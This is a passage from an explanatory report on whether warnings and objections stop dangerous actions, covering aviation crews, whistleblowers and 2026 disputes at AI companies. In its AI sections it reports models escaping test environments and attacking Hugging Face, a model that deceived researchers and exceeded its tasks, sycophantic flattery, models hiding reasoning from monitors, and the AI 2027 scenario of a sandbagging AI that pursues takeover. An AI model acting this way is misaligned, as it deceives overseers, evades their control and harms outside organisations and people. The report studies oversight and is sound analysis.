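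In the later studies, people made a risky decision themselves. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on past failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt the risk was lower, even when they had the same statistics as everyone else.

It is sometimes reasonable to feel safer after a run of good outcomes. In a made-up example, an operation has either a 5% or a 30% chance of failing each time, and both seem equally likely at first, so the average risk is 17.5%. After three attempts without a failure, the 5% figure is more likely, and the average falls to about 12%. But if people already know that the risk is 10%, three successes don't change it. And if they can see that an attempt nearly failed, the risk may be higher than they thought, as it was with the shuttle's eroded O-rings.

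None of the experiments described here tests whether hearing a heroic story makes people expect more refusals. Dillon and Tinsley's participants learned of escapes that were due to chance. In Petrov's story a person gets the credit, which could make listeners feel even safer if they think good people are more dependable than luck. The story could also make them more alert to how badly things nearly went. An experimenter could test this by telling the story to one of two groups, then asking both how many people in Petrov's position would do the same.

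## Surveys and accident records on speaking up and being heard

Accident records and workplace surveys show what people do when they have more to lose than the students in the laboratory, such as a co-pilot who contradicts the captain and still has to finish the flight with them. The best of these sources also use a complete list or a random sample, so they don't select people for being famous.

### Errors that nobody challenged

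U.S. airlines flying larger aircraft had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) carried out major investigations of 75 of them and concluded that the crew had caused or contributed to 37 of those. The NTSB's 1994 report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, covers all 37.

While one pilot flies, the other is supposed to watch for mistakes and point them out. In 31 of the 37 accidents (84%), somebody failed to do this at least once. In 19 of the 37, nobody challenged the last error that helped cause the accident. In one case, the captain hadn't worked out how long the remaining fuel would last, and the co-pilot didn't voice his own concern in time.

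The investigators could not tell whether the silent pilot had missed the mistake or had noticed it and said nothing, so the 84% combines the first two conditions for a stop. Failing to notice is part of the problem. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues cite an international review of 24 crashes in which crews flew controllable aircraft into the ground. In half of them, the crew had not monitored the flight properly.

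Crews had particular trouble challenging decisions. Poor tactical decisions made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of those that nobody challenged. The most common kind was a captain's failure to change plans when the situation required it, for example by continuing a bad landing approach. If a captain forgets a switch, the co-pilot can mention it, but telling a captain to abandon a landing means questioning his judgement. There is also no obvious moment to speak up, and the NTSB thought a co-pilot might keep waiting, hoping the captain would soon correct the mistake.

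The files contain only flights that went wrong, so these figures don't show that co-pilots usually keep quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that captains make 1,000 serious errors. Co-pilots challenge 900 of them, and captains then correct 880. That leaves 120 uncorrected errors, 100 of which nobody challenged. If each of the 120 is equally likely to cause a crash, about 83% of the crashes will involve an unchallenged error, even though co-pilots challenge 90% of all errors.

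The NTSB made one comparison with ordinary flights. Pilots usually take turns, so the captain is flying about half the time, but the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents. Among the 15 accidents that the NTSB thought least likely to be biased on this point, the captain was flying in 13. If captains and co-pilots were equally likely to be flying in an accident, a result that lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference may arise because co-pilots correct captains less reliably than captains correct co-pilots, or because a captain who is flying has less attention to spare for decisions, but the NTSB drew no conclusion.

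### Training co-pilots to speak and captains to listen

In the early 1980s airlines began teaching crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and make decisions together. Junior pilots practise asking questions, recommending what they think is best, and pressing the point even if it leads to conflict. Captains practise both making and receiving such challenges.

The full version of the training starts in the classroom. Whole crews then fly realistic scenarios in a simulator and watch themselves on video, and instructors reinforce the lessons on ordinary flights. Research by NASA and the aviation regulator had found that the classroom part isn't enough, since pilots' attitudes tended to return to their earlier level without further practice. The NTSB also suggested telling the flying pilot to make a deliberate mistake in the simulator for the other pilot to challenge.

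The best evidence on whether the training worked comes from cockpit recordings. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed 172 transcripts, all the suitable English ones they could find in three online databases. The accidents happened between 1962 and 2018 and involved airlines from 42 countries. In all but two of the accidents, somebody in the crew mentioned a hazard.

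This is compatible with the NTSB's finding because the same flight can be in both counts. The NTSB counted accidents with at least one unchallenged error, while Noort and colleagues counted accidents with at least one spoken warning. Noort and colleagues also defined warnings broadly, including remarks like "Lot of birds here" and hazards that the captain mentioned himself.

In the accidents studied, crews responded better to warnings after about 1981, when the training began, but also gave fewer of them. One explanation for the drop is that captains who listen the first time don't need a second warning. Another is that the training prevented the accidents in which speaking up would have helped, so those flights aren't in the sample. Responses improved mainly at airlines from countries where people are less accepting of differences in rank.

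Other records are no more decisive. The General Accounting Office (GAO) looked at 169 accidents involving major American airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not used the principles of the training correctly. This fits with the training being useful, but it doesn't show that crews who followed it had accidents less often. Flying became safer as the training spread, but aircraft and procedures were changing too. The training probably helped, but a good test of that would compare trained and untrained crews on all their flights, including the uneventful ones.

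### Warnings that captains heard

The transcripts also contain spoken warnings that failed. On Kalitta flight 808, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was too slow, the second time saying "keep your airspeed up". The rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light to guide their landing, and the captain asked where it was. The aircraft stalled and crashed. On Aeroflot flight 9981, the co-pilot wanted to abandon a dangerous landing. The captain asked why, and by the time he agreed it was too late. His question would have been reasonable with a minute to spare, but the landing continued while the co-pilot made his case. The Thiokol engineers similarly bore the burden of proof.

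Noort and colleagues found only good responses to warnings in 82 of the accidents and repeated poor responses in 33. But the coders looked only at the three turns of conversation after each warning, and they gave good ratings to captains who merely agreed. Even a crew that listens may be unable to prevent an accident. On Scandinavian Airlines flight 751, the crew recognised that the engines were failing but could do nothing about the ice that had got into them.

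Staying silent and being overruled need different remedies. Assertiveness training would have done little to help Kalitta's flight engineer, who had already spoken up twice. He needed a captain who listened, or a rule that required the crew to act on what he said.

Researchers have studied how people speak up much more than how others listen. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in organizations*, reviewed the research on how people respond to warnings and found 36 different terms or definitions for this behaviour. Only two of the 46 empirical studies in the review observed real behaviour, according to *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025). The others relied on people's memories or invented situations.

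The same article sets out a better way to code responses. A captain who considers a warning and reasonably declines to act on it counts as having listened, since some warnings are wrong. Pandolfo (2025), in *Safety listening*, applied this method to 412 aviation incidents. Crews who engaged with warnings tended to regain an accurate picture of their situation, and their incidents ended less badly. This may be partly because crews with milder problems had more time to talk.

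### How often employees report what they see

For the best-known study of silence at work, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed only 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes. Psych Safety's *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* reports that 34 of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, which draws on the same interviews, reports that employees tend to expect speaking up to bring trouble and change nothing.

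The 85% is the share of people who have *ever* felt unable to speak up, though people often quote it as a rate of silence. That share is bound to be high. Someone who speaks up on 91% of occasions still has an 85% chance of keeping quiet at least once in twenty occasions (1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85). The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but they provide almost no evidence of how often people object.

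A 2010 government survey of American federal employees comes much closer to measuring that. Dungan, Young and Waytz used it in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*. The survey went to a random sample of almost 72,000 people, and 58% replied. In the previous year, 3,770 of the respondents had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity at their agency.

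| What they did | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported it to someone with authority | 1,764 |
| Told only friends, family, co-workers or an unspecified "other" | 601 |
| Did not report it | 1,312 |
| Did not answer | 93 |

Of those who answered, 48% had told someone with authority. This measures the second condition directly, since everybody in the table had noticed something. But about 60% of the cases involved waste, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. The answers were also self-reported, and people who had reported something may have been keener to fill in the survey.

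Fear of reprisal predicted what these employees said they would do in a hypothetical case, but it did not clearly predict whether they had reported a real one. People were less likely to have reported if they worried that a matter might not be serious enough to report or that they lacked proof. Those who cared more about anonymity and protection had also reported less often.

Other surveys give broadly similar rates. The CFA Institute cites a 2011 survey in which 65% of American workers who had witnessed wrongdoing said they reported it. Noort and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, put the rate for safety concerns at about 44%. All three rates are far above the 9.4% who reported the unethical study in Amsterdam, perhaps because employees have longer to decide and know whom to tell.

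### Who exposes corporate fraud

Surveys rarely establish whether a report achieved anything, but fraud cases do, because the fraud eventually came out. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) started with shareholder lawsuits, which lawyers file almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price. Removing small companies and weak claims left 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Nearly all the suits were settled without a court establishing fraud.

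Management or the board revealed 64 of the cases, and other people exposed 152. Employees exposed 26 of those 152 (17%), more than any other group. Investors betting on a fall in the share price exposed 22, financial analysts 21, and journalists and industry regulators 20 each.

Dyck and colleagues looked for whoever started the process that brought a fraud to light. For Enron, they credit an article in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, whom many people call the Enron whistleblower.

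The 17% is not the chance that an employee who knows about a fraud will expose it. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so in most of these cases somebody probably knew and didn't expose it. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many there are by studying former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which came under extra scrutiny after the firm collapsed. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

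If that share applies to the earlier sample, employees exposed about 4% of all large frauds (26 ÷ 216 × ⅓). This is a rough estimate of how often an employee notices a fraud, objects and prevails. It is probably too low, because it leaves out frauds that managers quietly stopped after an internal complaint. But the 26 successes include frauds exposed only after the damage was done.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In the United States, people who reveal fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. Weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, so there was no sign that the rewards encouraged false accusations.

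### What happens to people who report

Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In the 2011 survey cited by the CFA Institute, only 22% of those who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation.

The 82% comes from about seventeen cases, and not all of them are clearly retaliation. One of the people counted was a HealthSouth executive who was sentenced to prison. Another was the new head of ICG, who left after forcing the company to reveal its problems and was running a different company within a year. The figure also excludes the employees who concealed their identity, more than a third of the total, and concealment may have protected them from punishment. But most of the named employees did suffer serious harm. One lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years,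 although he eventually received $70 million.

The survey covers reports of all kinds, including minor ones, so its 22% is a better guide to the risk of an ordinary complaint. The 82% better reflects the risk of publicly exposing something that threatens the whole company. Both figures cover only people who spoke up. Those who expected the worst treatment may have kept quiet, and if so, the risk for a typical witness is higher than these figures suggest.

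### Estimates for the four conditions

These records support a rough estimate for only one of the four conditions.

| Condition | Best estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the danger | None | Nobody knows how many dangers went unnoticed |
| Someone objects | About half of individual witnesses (44–65%) | Relies mostly on people's own accounts, and few of the cases involved physical danger |
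| The objection prevails | None | Crash files omit the flights that a warning saved |
| The halt holds | None | None of these studies followed a halt to see whether it lasted |

Nobody can calculate the chance of a stop without the other three figures. But that chance can't be higher than the estimate for any single condition, so it is at most about one half if only one person notices a danger.

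## Internal warnings at AI companies

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

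The New York Times revealed the emails in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The headline is slightly misleading, because the executives read and answered the warning, so they overruled the employees rather than ignoring them.

### Monitoring and security at OpenAI

The reporters saw the emails, but for the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards, they relied on the employees, who spoke anonymously. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster. Employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief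 executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved.

OpenAI's own account supports the employees on the main point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its models and on frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running cybersecurity evaluations, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, so their runs may well have been among those OpenAI did not monitor.

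Heeding the emails might still not have prevented the attack, because monitoring detects a model's misbehavior but does not contain the model. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the hack surprised OpenAI's officials. With better monitoring, they would probably have learned of it sooner.

Other employees had been complaining about security for years. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, five people say that staff raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and took them to OpenAI's leaders and board. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects. The employees argued that a foreign government could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some concluded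 that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that much of its most sensitive work is stored separately under strict controls. The shared code does not include the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face attack, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one source. If so, the company did act on the warnings, but only after the attack.

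In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty, the news site Ifeng reported in November. Former employees told Reuters that the discovery hadn't surprised them. This may be partly hindsight, because they had described a different danger. The engineer is also alleged to have used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which is closer to what they had described.

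### The Tumbler Ridge attack

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

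Accounts conflict about the decision not to call the police. The Wall Street Journal reported soon after the attack that employees had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders had decided against it. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it said the user's account had not met that threshold.

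The third account, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), describes thirty complaints filed on 2 September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. In one complaint, the plaintiffs make this allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. They add that someone in his chain of command may have made the decision instead.

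Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but no court has ruled on the dispute over who made the decision and why.

OpenAI's denial concerns who decided and why. Even if the denial is true, investigators could have recommended a referral that someone else turned down. The investigators could have thought the threat credible, while whoever applied the company's rule thought it was not *imminent*. Even someone sure the attack would happen would find it hard to call it imminent eight months beforehand.

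If that is what happened, the rule was at least as much to blame as the person who applied it. A lower threshold would have caught this case, but it would also have sent the police to many people who write about violence and never commit any. It's unknown whether the police could have prevented the attack. There is fairly good evidence that staff urged a referral, but the claim that executives overruled them to protect the company's image remains an allegation.

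### Testers who felt that something was off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of a smaller mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update liked it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before its release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

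OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI says releasing the update was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and user trials over the testers (Willison (2025)). That describes the decision fairly, but the warning was also weak. The testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release test for it, so nobody could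 easily check whether the testers' unease was justified.

The account also omits how many earlier updates had felt slightly off and turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight a vague feeling deserved. But delaying the update for a week would have done little harm.

OpenAI promised to make it easier for such a warning to stop a release. Its existing tests could block a release mainly over harm that a malicious user might do. The company said it would now also block releases over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even if the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

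### Halts and who ordered them

Companies and governments have also stopped things. Four halts in 2026 had these lengths:

| What stopped | Who stopped it | How long the halt lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic models, in June | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| Training of OpenAI's latest models, in summer | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September | OpenAI | The model never came out, but a successor did by November |
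| Training of Anthropic's next model, in November | Anthropic | At least six weeks, and still in force in early December |

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" on the legal site Lawfare (October 2026). This is the clearest example of an outside veto over an AI system, because the department did not have to persuade anyone at Anthropic.

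It is much less clear whether the danger was real. Lawfare considers the government's approach a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the June halt prevented harm or whether nineteen days were enough to fix whatever was wrong.

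OpenAI's pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which also hit four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

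Ten days later, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run. On 1 September, it rated its new model Astra as the first to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

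Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the pause possibly the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of cyber risk. OpenAI confirms the pause in its documents but attributes it to the attack and to early evidence of what Astra could do, not to anyone's objection. The employees' emails had not slowed the tests before the attack did.

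OpenAI says the new safeguards caused great cost and delays. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues, however, that pauses in training will not mean very much if OpenAI can train a more advanced model in about a week. A two-week pause is useful if people spend it repairing the test environment, as OpenAI says it did, but it does much less to slow the technology.

OpenAI also introduced a rule that could matter more than the pause. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The teams are therefore expected to stop even if they are unsure the violation is real, whereas NASA launched Challenger despite engineers' doubts about its O-rings. The rule still depends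 on people following it when a pause is expensive.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. At about the same time, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models (*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构*, 2026).

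In this case the evidence of danger came before the release, and the company acted on it. Nobody has become famous for the decision, perhaps because a failed test attracts less attention than a lone objector. The cancellation kept one version from the public and gave OpenAI several weeks to work on the next. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the best models.

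Anthropic's halt was more unusual because no incident prompted it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

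Smaller experiments continue during the delay. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies how fast AI is advancing, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The delay's main benefit may therefore be better security rather than extra time for the world to prepare. Anthropic's leaders ordered the halt and can end it, so it will last only as long as they are willing to accept its drawbacks.

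### When a rival takes the work

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic and the Department of War* discusses this dispute.

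Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions still differed widely in September. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's model Mythos on the same day that OpenAI began releasing Astra, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from using advanced AI. It is harder to say whether it prevented the two uses Anthropic objected to. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. If those limits hold, Anthropic may have influenced the terms even though it lost the work. If not, the refusal only changed which company supplied the models. People outside the Pentagon can't easily check how it uses them.

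Having several possible suppliers reverses the arithmetic of a veto. When three officers must all consent to a launch, each additional officer makes a stop more likely. When a customer needs only one willing supplier, each additional supplier makes a stop less likely. Suppose that five companies could supply a system, and that each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is

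0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So the customer would find a supplier about two times in three, even though each company would probably refuse. In practice the companies do not decide independently. One refusal might embarrass the others into refusing too, but it also makes the contract more valuable to whoever accepts it.

A refusal still matters if no rival can do the same work, or if finding a replacement takes long enough for people to reconsider. It also keeps the refusing company from doing harm itself. But to stop a deployment, someone needs power over every supplier or over the customer.

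In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last. The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. A law firm's review later concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, though people sometimes describe it as a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI.

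### Staff fears in November 2026

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful models they have built (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

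One fear is that people may not notice the danger at all. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it shouldn't, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A more capable model might also find better ways to cheat during training, when it is rewarded for passing tests.

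Employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

These warnings don't yet fit any of the four outcomes in the table, because the companies haven't released the models in question and nobody knows what would happen if they did.

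The news story's more than two dozen sources aren't a representative sample of the companies' thousands of employees, because they chose to talk or a reporter chose to call them. A petition called Pacing the Frontier is a better sign of how common such worries are. According to a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees had signed it. But someone can sign a petition about the pace of the industry without objecting to the release of a particular model.

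The employees discussed keeping the most powerful models inside the company. That would stop the public from misusing them, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Someone who plans to object only when a release is announced may be too late, because a company can give a model important work, or lose control of it, long before then.

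### Whistleblower protection

Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them in the autumn of 2026. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. They wrote to the company's safety committees that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that nobody knew what was allowed any more. They deny being the source of a leak to The Information.

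OpenAI responded to controversy over its firing of safety team members with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It isn't established that the company fired them for raising concerns. But colleagues who suspect it did may become more careful about raising their own, even if they are wrong about the reason.

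The main American law written for such employees is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. To be protected, the employee must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

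The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

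Many of the warnings described above would fit SB 53's protections poorly. The testers of GPT-4o were worried about an odd personality, not about mass deaths. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed and injured fewer than 50 people, so even a correct prediction of it would not have met the law's threshold. The two employees who asked for better monitoring might qualify, especially if the company was breaking safety commitments that the law required it to keep. In general, the law gives more protection to employees who can already describe a catastrophe than to those who have noticed something strange and want someone to look into it. It also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

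The law requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors and officers of reports at least once a quarter. This should make warnings more likely to be heard, but the law gives employees no power to stop a release.

Other laws cover some of the gaps. California already protected employees who report violations of the law to a supervisor or a government agency. Federal law protects people who report fraud against shareholders, which includes employees of Anthropic now that it has gone public, but a company can build something dangerous without committing fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed protecting employees nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety. The European Union's general whistleblowing rules have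 applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Protecting people who report problems might lead to more mistaken reports as well as more accurate ones, as it did in Mechtenberg and colleagues' laboratory game. Mistaken reports would be a smaller problem at AI companies than in a game where every report is either true or false, because investigating a mistaken warning about monitoring may still reveal how good the monitoring is.

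### How leaks and lawsuits choose the cases

A warning inside an AI company usually becomes public because somebody leaks it, sues the company or announces a halt. Each of these makes some outcomes more likely to become public than others, so the cases above can't show how often companies heed their employees.

A lawsuit requires someone who has suffered harm, which excludes nearly all false alarms and every danger that a company averted. Lawyers also have a reason to look for a warning, because a company that knew about a danger is easier to blame than one that didn't. The first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, in April, accused OpenAI of failing to call the police. The September complaints added the allegation that Lehane's team had overruled the investigators. The lawyers may have learned more in the meantime. If the cases go to trial, sworn testimony and internal documents could show whether the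 allegation is true, but a settlement might keep that evidence private.

Journalists can report on a warning before anyone has been harmed, as Axios did in November, but readers are less likely to be interested in an email about how tests are monitored. The New York Times published its story about the two employees more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face made their concern look prophetic. Employees whose fears did not come true have little reason to leak their emails.

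Contracts have hidden some warnings too. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. It dropped this practice after Vox reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. An employee bound by such an agreement could be silent for reasons unrelated to the company's safety.

Companies choose which of their own halts to publicise, and a halt announced by a chief executive makes the company look responsible. A team leader who delays a release for a week because a tester is uneasy has also heeded a warning, but smaller halts like this probably go unrecorded.

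All the overruled warnings described above come from OpenAI, possibly because its security is worse than its rivals'. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's systems caused more incidents of concerning behaviour than any other company's, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor controls and careless training. He added that other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments, and their employees may have sent similar emails that have not leaked. OpenAI makes the best-known AI product and has many former employees who talk to the press, so its internal disputes are more likely to become news.

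SB 53 should provide a somewhat less selective record. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports received from employees under the law. The summary will include warnings that turned out to be mistaken, but it will leave out those that employees give only to their managers.

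## Whether the historical record carries over to AI deployment

As far as anyone knows, no AI company has yet come within one decision of a catastrophe, so anyone who wants to study such a decision in detail has to imagine one. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues did this in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. Its two endings split at a committee vote on whether to keep using a dangerous AI system.

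### The vote in *AI 2027*

In the scenario's September 2027, an American company called OpenBrain relies on 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 to do research. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety researchers circulate a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4 until they know what is wrong. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

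Then someone leaks the memo to The New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and the chief executive, pretending to be neutral, suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra training and monitoring.

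In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and in 2030 the AIs kill everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies used to communicate, brings in outside experts and questions isolated copies, which contradict one another. It then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Humans stay in control, but only a small group of executives and officials holds that control.

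Which ending happens depends on two people's votes, and the scenario gives no evidence of how likely they are to change their minds. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by working out what would most probably keep humans in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

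That ending also depends on more than the vote. OpenBrain loses its lead over China and regains it only because the President makes the other leading American companies sell it most of their computing power. Its researchers must also find a safer way to train AI within a few months, or the time the vote gives them will be of little use.

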